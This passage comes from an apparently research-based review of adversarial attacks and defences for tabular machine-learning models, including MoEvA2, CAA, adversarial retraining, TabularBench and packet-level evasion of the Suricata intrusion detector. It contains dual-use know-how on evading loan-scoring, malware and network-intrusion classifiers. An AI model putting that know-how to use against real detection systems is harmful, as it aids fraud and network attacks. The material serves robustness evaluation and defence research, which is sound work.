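For a neural network, CAA is the best default. An evaluator can test whether its first stage, CAPGD, is worth running by trying it on 100 records. If CAPGD succeeds on none of them, its success rate is probably below 3%, and the time is better used for more generations of MoEvA2.

If CAPGD fails on one network but works on another with the same data and rules, the evaluator should suspect that the gradient is the problem and test the first network on adversarial examples made for the second. For tree models, the evaluator should use MoEvA2 along with adversarial examples made for several neural networks. If the system returns only decisions, the evaluator needs either a surrogate model or a decision-based attack that enforces the rules.

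## Does training on the examples it finds protect a model?

The obvious defence against MoEvA2 is adversarial retraining. The defender attacks their own model, gives the successful examples their correct label, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. This has nearly or completely stopped the attack on some models but barely reduced its success on others. The usual measure of robustness ignores false alarms, so some models look robust only because they flag far more harmless records.

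### Retraining on the search's own output

Ghamizi and colleagues generated 4,000 valid adversarial examples with CoEvA2, retrained the bank's forest on them, and attacked it again, starting from 4,000 new refused requests. The attack failed every time. The researchers call the system immune to their attack, but they tried no other attack and don't report how accurate the retrained forest was on ordinary requests.

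This result may have occurred because the retrained forest learned to reject enormous overdrafts, which takes only one cut-off on the amount. CoEvA2 also maximises the overdraft, and its successful runs ended with requests for 100 million currency units. With such a cut-off in place, CoEvA2 would keep generating these requests and failing, while an attacker who asked for 5,000 might still succeed. The researchers suggest running the retrained forest alongside the original and treating a request as a likely attack if only the original approves it.

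In 2022, Simonetto and colleagues retrained models on MoEvA2's examples. They gave the attack four times the defence's perturbation budget (4.0 against 1.0 on botnet traffic, and 0.2 against 0.05 on the other datasets). This is a convention in the field, and a sensible one, because a real attacker can exceed the distance the defender prepared for. They also tested constraint augmentation, which adds artificial features and rules. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate in per cent.

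| Model | Dataset | No defence | Retraining | Constraint augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LCLD | 97.48 | 85.20 | 80.43 | 77.23 |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 100.00 | 0.8 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Random forest | LCLD | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Random forest | Malware | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| Random forest | URL | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

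Retraining nearly eliminated the attack's success against the botnet neural network and the loan random forest. On malware, it stopped the attack from succeeding on only 21 of 1,308 programs. The results for the botnet random forest changed by too few records to show whether retraining helped or hurt.

Tripling the number of adversarial examples to about 94,000 helped the loan network only a little, lowering the attack's success rate from 85.20% to 82.00%.

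The kind of example used for retraining matters more. In a comparison that used the same number of examples from the same loans, MoEvA2's success rate was 94.90% after retraining on C-PGD's examples and 85.20% after retraining on MoEvA2's. MoEvA2's examples even gave better protection against C-PGD, whose success rate fell to 2.70%, compared with 8.78% after retraining on C-PGD's examples.

I am cautious about the loan forest's 3.90%. Later studies tested similar forests with adversarial examples made on neural networks and found that direct search had missed many valid examples. The 2022 study didn't run this test on the retrained forest.

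Retraining also changes the balance of the training data, because every added example belongs to class 1. Adding 94,000 examples to the loan data raises the share of bad loans from 20% to about 27%. A model trained on that mix may classify more loans as bad, which would lower the attack's success rate without making the model better at telling good loans from bad. The paper doesn't report how many good loans the retrained models classified as bad.

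### Constraint augmentation

Constraint augmentation gives the model extra features that depend on pairs of existing ones. For features x₁ and x₂, the new feature is

e = (x₁ ≥ average of x₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ average of x₂).

XOR means "exclusive or", so e is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. A new rule requires e to match this definition.

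Suppose the average income is $75,000 and the average loan is $15,000. For an applicant who earns $70,000 and asks for $10,000, both tests are false and e is 0. If an attack raises the income to $80,000, e must change to 1, or the record breaks the rule.

Simonetto and colleagues limited the number of pairs by using only the mutable features that mattered most to the model's predictions. Their formula gives five features and ten pairs for the 47 loan inputs, and 19 features and 171 pairs for the botnet data. They trained the models on the extra features and assumed that the attacker knew the new rules. They report that the models performed about as well as before on ordinary records.

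The defence worked about as well as retraining overall, and combining the two gave the lowest success rates on the loan and phishing data. (For the loan network, one of the paper's tables gives 77.43% instead of 77.23%.)

### A more robust model or a harder search?

The detailed results for the loan network suggest that constraint augmentation mostly makes the search harder. The table shows results after retraining on the larger set of examples, and separates candidates that fool the model from those that also obey the rules.

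| Defence | Fools the model (%) | Also obeys the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Retraining | 89.00 | 82.00 |
| Constraint augmentation | 93.33 | 80.43 |
| Both | 89.23 | 77.23 |

With constraint augmentation, the search could still fool the network on 93.33% of loans. But on about 13% of loans, every candidate that fooled the network broke the rules, compared with about 2% without a defence. Retraining did more to make the network itself harder to fool.

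The distance budget may have contributed too. The paper doesn't specify whether its distance includes the extra features. If it does, moving one loan feature past its average changes four extra features by 1 each, a distance of 2 against a budget of 0.2. On the botnet data, the same move changes 18 extra features, a distance of about 4.24 against a budget of 4.0. In that case, the attack couldn't move any of the selected features past its average unless it moved all of them at once. This could explain why the success rate on the botnet network fell to zero.

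A real attacker would face neither obstacle, because the bank's own software would calculate the extra features from the rest of the application. Those features would always be consistent, and changing them would take the attacker no effort.

An attack can do the same by recalculating the extra features after every mutation and leaving them out of the distance. Simonetto and colleagues already built a similar repair step into CAPGD, although it would need an added XOR operator here. With such a step, the new rules would always hold, and the search would be attacking an ordinary classifier again. That classifier might be more or less robust than the original, since moving one feature past its average now changes several of the model's inputs. The 2022 paper doesn't test this attack, so its results for constraint augmentation are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

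### Training on gradient examples

MoEvA2 is too slow to run at every step of training, so the usual alternative is Madry's adversarial training, which makes new examples throughout with a gradient attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared this with standard training on the five networks from the earlier sections. The table shows robust accuracy under CAA, first with standard training and then with adversarial training.

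| Network | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.1 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

(The paper's main table gives 50.3 for STG on WiDS with standard training, but its detailed results give 63.8.)

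Some of these gains are large and have only small drawbacks. After this training, RLN caught 63.0% of bad loans under attack, up from none, while the share of good loans it refused rose only from about 37% to 39%. On botnet traffic, VIME's robust accuracy more than doubled with no loss of precision (the share of flagged records that are botnet traffic).

The paper's own table shows that adversarial training made some models worse, which contradicts its claim that robust accuracy improved in every case. STG got much worse on loans and intensive-care patients. It caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack, down from 66.4%. TabNet stopped catching bad loans altogether and caught almost no botnet traffic.

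Networks trained this way can still be weak against the search, like the phishing networks in the 2023 study. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that the adversarially trained RLN kept 81.3% accuracy on phishing addresses under CAPGD but only 52.3% under CAA, which adds MoEvA2 to CAPGD. TabTransformer's results were almost the same. On loans, adding MoEvA2 lowered RLN's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

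### Models that flag everything

Robust accuracy is recall (the share of bad cases caught) under attack. A model that flags every record gets a perfect score, because no change to a record can make the model accept it.

A 2024 snapshot of TabularBench's leaderboard shows how misleading robust accuracy can be. Among the STG models for botnet detection, the top entry has a robust accuracy of 98.3%. Its recall without an attack is also 98.3%, but its precision is 1.3%. By my calculation, it catches about 400 of the 407 botnet records in the test set but also flags about 31,000 harmless ones, more than half of the total. The ordinary STG model, which ranks lower, catches 388 with about seven false alarms, and the attack doesn't affect it either.

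The full results include 17 models with a robust accuracy of 100%, all trained partly on synthetic data. Each model's precision equals the share of the critical class in the data: 0.7% for botnet traffic, 9.0% for intensive-care patients and 20.1% for loans. A model that flags all or nearly all examples as critical would have this precision.

Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of their main figures, and the leaderboard lists precision next to robust accuracy. They looked for a cause of the collapse by comparing synthetic loans from a generator that led to it with those from one that didn't, but found no clear difference.

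Low thresholds are probably part of the problem. Of the 17 models, 14 still rank records clearly better than chance, with an AUROC of at least 0.68. Raising their thresholds would let them accept harmless records again, but an attacker could then try to get malicious records under the threshold too. Their robustness at a usable threshold is therefore unknown. A fairer comparison would set every model's threshold to flag the same share of harmless records, say 5%, before running the attack.

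Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 11.0% to 91.8%, but the share of harmless addresses it flagged rose from about 5% to 59%. STG did much better, reaching 90.0% robust accuracy while the share of harmless addresses it flagged rose from 9% to about 22%.

### What TabularBench found about synthetic data

TabularBench's main experiment combined both kinds of training with six ways of making extra records. Five use generative models, such as CTGAN and TVAE, which learn to produce records that resemble the training data. The sixth, Cutmix, mixes half of the features of two records of the same class. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records.

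The results for VIME on loans show both the promise of this approach and the problem with the metric. I calculated the last column from the published accuracy and recall.

| Training | Bad loans caught (%) | Still caught under CAA (%) | Good loans refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Adversarial | 65.5 | 10.4 | 35 |
| Adversarial, with Cutmix | 57.0 | 52.9 | 29 |
| Adversarial, with TVAE | 67.8 | 66.1 | 39 |
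| Adversarial, with CTGAN | 78.9 | 76.8 | 53 |

The TVAE model is more impressive than the CTGAN model. It behaves much like the standard model on ordinary applications, and the attack hardly affects it. The CTGAN model has the highest robust accuracy, but it rejects more than half of all good loans.

No method of adding synthetic data was best for every network and dataset. With adversarial training, Cutmix gave the highest robust accuracy in seven of the 20 combinations, and using no synthetic data was best in four. The paper names CTGAN as the best method for accuracy without an attack, but this, like robust accuracy, is measured as recall on the critical class. With standard training, CTGAN raised STG's recall on bad loans from 66.0% to 84.1% but lowered its accuracy on all loans from 64.6% to 50.3%.

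Simonetto and colleagues also found that accuracy without an attack is a weak predictor of robustness after standard training but a much stronger one after adversarial training. On loan data, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this probably comes from the metric itself, because a model that flags more records tends to score higher on both measures.

Their warning about attacks that ignore domain rules doesn't depend on how many records a model flags. Such an attack left the ordinary TabNet botnet model at 96.1% accuracy because it produced no valid adversarial examples. CAA reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

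### Defending foundation models through their context

Because tabular foundation models rely on a context of labelled examples, a defender can leave the model's weights alone and change the context instead. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* calls this adversarial in-context learning. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
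3. Replace the attacked records with their adversarial versions, keeping the correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat with new splits for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a record, so the changes don't build up over the rounds. The defence used a budget of 0.3 and the final attack 0.5. The study compared this method with fine-tuning, which updates the weights. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA.

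| Model | Dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning with CAA | Context from CAPGD | Context from CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 9.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 25.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | WiDS | 30.8 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 10.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| TabICL | URL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| TabICL | WiDS | 30.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

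Contexts made with CAA gave the best result in all six cases. Precision fell by less than three points in every case, so these gains don't come from flagging many more records.

Adding the search's examples to a model's context can also protect it much better than using gradient examples alone. On phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 with a context made by CAPGD was 94.7% accurate against CAPGD but only 25.9% accurate against CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Adding MoEvA2's examples to the context raised accuracy against CAA to 69.4%. The loan network in 2022 was likewise still vulnerable to the search when it had seen only gradient examples.

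Ordinary networks can do better after adversarial training, at least on loans, where TabTransformer reached 69.9% in the same study. But STG and TabNet nearly or completely stopped catching bad loans, while the foundation models improved on all three datasets.

The study tested the new contexts with the same attack that produced the best of them. On phishing addresses, adversarial examples made on RLN had been slightly more effective against the undefended TabICL than those made by attacking TabICL directly. Testing the defended model with examples made on RLN, and with a longer search, would be a good way to find out whether the protection extends beyond the attack used to build it.

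## Could an attacker really submit the records it finds?

MoEvA2 returns a row of numbers, but an attacker has to submit a loan application, a web address or a program. Saying that such an attack works could mean three different things:

- the record satisfies the written constraints;
- some real object has these features;
- the attacker can produce that object and gain something from it.

MoEvA2 only checks the constraints. Whether the rest is also true depends on the domain and on how complete the rules are.

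### From records back to objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the vector a model receives, from problem-space attacks, which change the object itself. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a record x = φ(z). For software, φ usually can't be inverted, because many programs can map to the same record and some records match no program. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find an object that maps to a chosen record.

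Even if every real object obeys the written rules, a record that obeys them may match no real object, although Simonetto and colleagues say at one point in their 2022 paper that the constraints guarantee feasibility. In set notation,

records the attacker can produce ⊆ records of real objects ⊆ records that satisfy the rules,

and MoEvA2 searches the largest of these sets.

An attacker doesn't need to match the record exactly, since an object with similar features may fool the model too. But changing an object to adjust one feature often changes others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose MoEvA2 finds that the model approves a loan if the amount falls from $10,000 to $9,500 and the instalment falls to match. The applicant asks for $9,500, and the lender's software calculates the instalment. If the lender also changes the interest rate for the smaller loan, the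 model scores a record that MoEvA2 may never have tested.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that the designer of a problem-space attack should specify. For a loan application, they might be:

- available transformations: an applicant can ask for a different amount, but can't set the interest rate;
- preserved semantics: the loan must still pay out enough to be worth the trouble;
- plausibility: the application must look normal to a loan officer;
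- robustness to preprocessing: a false income must survive any checks outside the model, such as a request for payslips.

MoEvA2 partly covers the available transformations through its immutable features and bounds. Its distance objective is a rough substitute for plausibility, and MoEvA2 does not address the other two.

An attack can meet all four requirements in at least one domain, Android malware. Pierazzi and colleagues altered malicious apps by automated transplantation, which moves working code from one program into another. The altered apps evaded both a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, and each app took a few minutes to make on average.

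Simonetto and colleagues reply that problem-space attacks guarantee feasible examples but require someone to define the transformations separately for each domain. Changing and checking real objects also takes more computation than changing vectors. These are good reasons to use MoEvA2 for comparing models across unrelated datasets, but a record it finds is only a candidate for a real attack.

### How big is the gap on each dataset?

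The gap is probably smallest for loans, because applicants fill in some of the features themselves. The loan experiments freeze only the features the lender controls, but how they treat features that neither side sets directly, such as the number of open accounts, is less clear. The attack can presumably change the number of open accounts, the total number of accounts, or both, because the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts would have no effect if both were frozen. A real applicant could open another account, but that takes time and changes the rest of their credit history.

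A phishing attacker can choose the text of a web address, but the dataset also includes the site's page rank and whether Google has indexed it, which are harder to control. For botnet traffic, the number of packets received depends partly on what other machines send back.

Nobody can choose an intensive-care patient's test results, so the only realistic attacker is someone who can edit hospital records. Because that person only has to change the database entry, an adversarial record that passes the hospital software's checks is a real attack.

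### Incomplete and contradictory rules

A missing rule matters more in a search than in ordinary data checking, because the search may exploit it. Suppose the only rule about length is that a hostname cannot be longer than the whole web address. A record with a 20-character address, an 18-character hostname and five slashes obeys this rule. No such address can exist, because the five slashes would have to fit in the two characters outside the hostname.

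MoEvA2's rules come from its authors' analysis of each dataset, which is common practice. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 14 studies wrote relations between features by hand and five extracted them automatically. Another 13 relied on indirect methods, mostly generative models that imitate real data. The review cites work in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules. Learned rules can also be wrong, as some of CaFA's were. Hand-written rules are probably more accurate, but it is hard to tell how many are missing.

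Rules can also exclude real records. The loan bounds come only from the training set, a random three quarters of the data. If a single loan has the highest income in the dataset, there is a one in four chance that it is in the test set and breaks the bound.

In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that bounds and relations can contradict each other, which can lead to invalid examples when the perturbation budget is large. For example, suppose the training data includes loans of up to $40,000 and rates of up to 2.5% a month, but nobody borrowed the maximum at the highest rate, so the largest instalment is $1,500. A 36-month loan with both maximums needs an instalment of $1,698, which exceeds the $1,500 bound, so no instalment can satisfy both the bound and the relation.

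CAA checks every record before counting it as a success, so these contradictions should make models look more robust than they are. This may have happened in the loan experiments. Raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy for four of the five networks, including from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG, even though every example within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The cause is probably CAPGD, because MoEvA2's published search doesn't use the budget. CAPGD's steps grow with the budget and may move records into regions where the rules conflict, though larger steps could also weaken the attack on their own.

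### What does the distance measure?

The budget is supposed to keep changes hard to notice. Simonetto and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the alternatives to L2 on people or compared them with one another, and that their attacks also work with other measures. These are reasonable grounds for using L2 by default, but they don't show that it reflects what an attacker can do or what an inspector would notice.

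Scaling can make the measure quite arbitrary. If the highest income in the data is $10 million, a budget of 0.2 allows an applicant to add $2 million to their income but not to switch from a 36-month loan to a 60-month one, even though switching only requires ticking a different box.

The budgets are hard to justify as limits on what people would notice. On botnet traffic, the 2022 budget of 4 lets an attack move 16 features across their full range, or all 432 mutable features by about 19% of their ranges. The 2024 budget of 0.5 lets it move all 432 by only about 2.4%. People probably don't inspect hundreds of traffic statistics by eye, either. At the bank that CoEvA2 attacked, a successful request skipped human review even if it looked odd.

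Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 used this kind of distance as an attack objective. They suggest that researchers use it because it fits methods from image recognition and no standard alternative exists. Among the other approaches the review describes, Kireev and colleagues weight each change by its real-world cost, and Cartella and colleagues use the probability that a human inspector checks the feature. Gressel and colleagues argue that researchers should judge plausibility on the original object, since a large change in the features may be barely visible there. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly found that limits on feature-space distance matter less for problem-space attacks.

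### Knowledge and profit

The attack assumes knowledge of the features, the rules and the model's probabilities, which is more than most outsiders have. The best defence of this assumption is that MoEvA2 is meant for assessing robustness, and developers testing their own model have all three.

MoEvA2's success rate is still neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve. It can be too high, because some of the records may be impossible to produce, or too low, because the search misses valid examples.

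MoEvA2 also has no measure of profit. CoEvA2 had one in its overdraft objective, and Dyrmishi and colleagues single it out for measuring success by the money the bank would lose. MoEvA2's experiments count a bad loan that passes for the full amount the same as one that passes because the applicant asks for very little. The malware rules check that a program's import counts agree, but not that the altered program would run or do any harm.

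### AGONI: evolving packets instead of records

*AGONI* (Thomas, 2023), a master's thesis, applies multi-objective genetic search directly to network packets. A packet contains data and headers, which hold values such as addresses, lengths and checksums (numbers that reveal transmission errors). Many of these values depend on one another, so random changes easily produce a packet that a network would reject.

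AGONI's two objectives are the packet's similarity to harmless traffic and its "adversarial distance", presumably from the original malicious packet. It applies validity as a constraint throughout the search rather than as a third objective, whereas MoEvA2 lets invalid candidates survive and penalises them.

Thomas reports that 99.93% of the generated packets got past Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system. In a comparison of four methods, only AGONI consistently produced valid adversarial packets. Random generation succeeded 82% of the time, Boundary Attack 0%, and a version of Boundary Attack adapted to network rules 74%.

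The 82% for random generation suggests that the task was fairly easy. The Suricata result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many unaltered malicious packets the system lets through, because a single packet may not contain enough information to identify an attack.

AGONI comes closer than MoEvA2 to producing a real object, but only one packet at a time. Thomas says the ultimate goal is a sequence of packets that evades detection while the attack still works, but places this outside the scope of the thesis. MoEvA2 alters botnet records that summarise many packets, so they are closer to describing a whole attack, but nobody has shown that real traffic could produce the altered records. AGONI is also less general than MoEvA2 because it works only on packets.

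### How recent evaluations treat realism

Three recent works examine how realistic attacks on tabular data are. Two of them run attacks, but neither includes an evolutionary attack or enforces rules between features.

| Work | Attacks covered | Evolutionary attacks? | Rules between features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues (2025) | Those in 53 published studies | Yes, including CoEvA2 and MoEvA2 | Counts the studies that consider them |
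| *TabAttackBench* (2025) | Five gradient attacks | No | No, but one measure uses correlations |
| AURORA (November 2026) | Five existing attacks | No | Left for future work |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies they reviewed considered whether adversarial examples were feasible. Only 11 considered whether the examples would look plausible, and six whether they kept their meaning. Researchers don't agree on how these ideas relate, or even on whether feasibility is part of plausibility. The review leaves out attacks that act before feature extraction, so it can't show how often researchers go on to build real objects.

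*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on 11 datasets and measures how noticeable the changes are. It records the distance from the original, the number of altered features, how unusual the change is given how features normally vary together, and how much it affects features with a narrow spread. On the Adult census dataset, three attacks produced statistical outliers nearly every time, while the Carlini and Wagner attack did so 14% to 34% of the time. These measures can flag an odd combination of values, but not a slightly wrong instalment.

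They can also miss impossible records. Adult has eight categorical features spread over 99 one-hot columns, so changing all eight alters only 16 columns. He et al. report that PGD changed about half of the categorical features. If they counted columns, as their count of 99 categorical features suggests, those records cannot be valid.

AURORA, the open-source tool by Silva and colleagues, instead reduces the credit an attack gets for unrealistic examples. It calculates a distance D that combines changes to scaled numerical features with the number of changed one-hot columns. The threshold is

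θ = 2 × (number of categorical features) + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features.

If x is the amount by which D exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't, AURORA multiplies the attack's success rate by

- 1 if x = 0;
- 1 − 0.9x/θ if 0 < x ≤ θ;
- θ / (20(x − θ/2)) if x > θ.

In a test on network traffic, unconstrained HopSkipJump reached its target class on every record. Because its distance was 145.6 and the threshold was 4.02, the multiplier was about 0.0014, which reduced the success rate from 100% to 0.14%.

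The adjustment works well for such extreme cases but can leave small violations unpenalized. According to the paper's description, AURORA penalizes invalid categories only when the distance is over the threshold. A record with two protocols active at once could therefore get full credit if it is otherwise close to the original. TabularBench is stricter and counts any attempt that breaks a rule as a failure.

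AURORA's overall robustness score also depends heavily on which attacks the tester runs. In the worst case, the model scored 73 out of 100 against attacks that ignored feature types and 13 against a set suited to tabular data. Most of that drop came from A2PM, which was only in the second set. Without A2PM, the published formula gives about 55.
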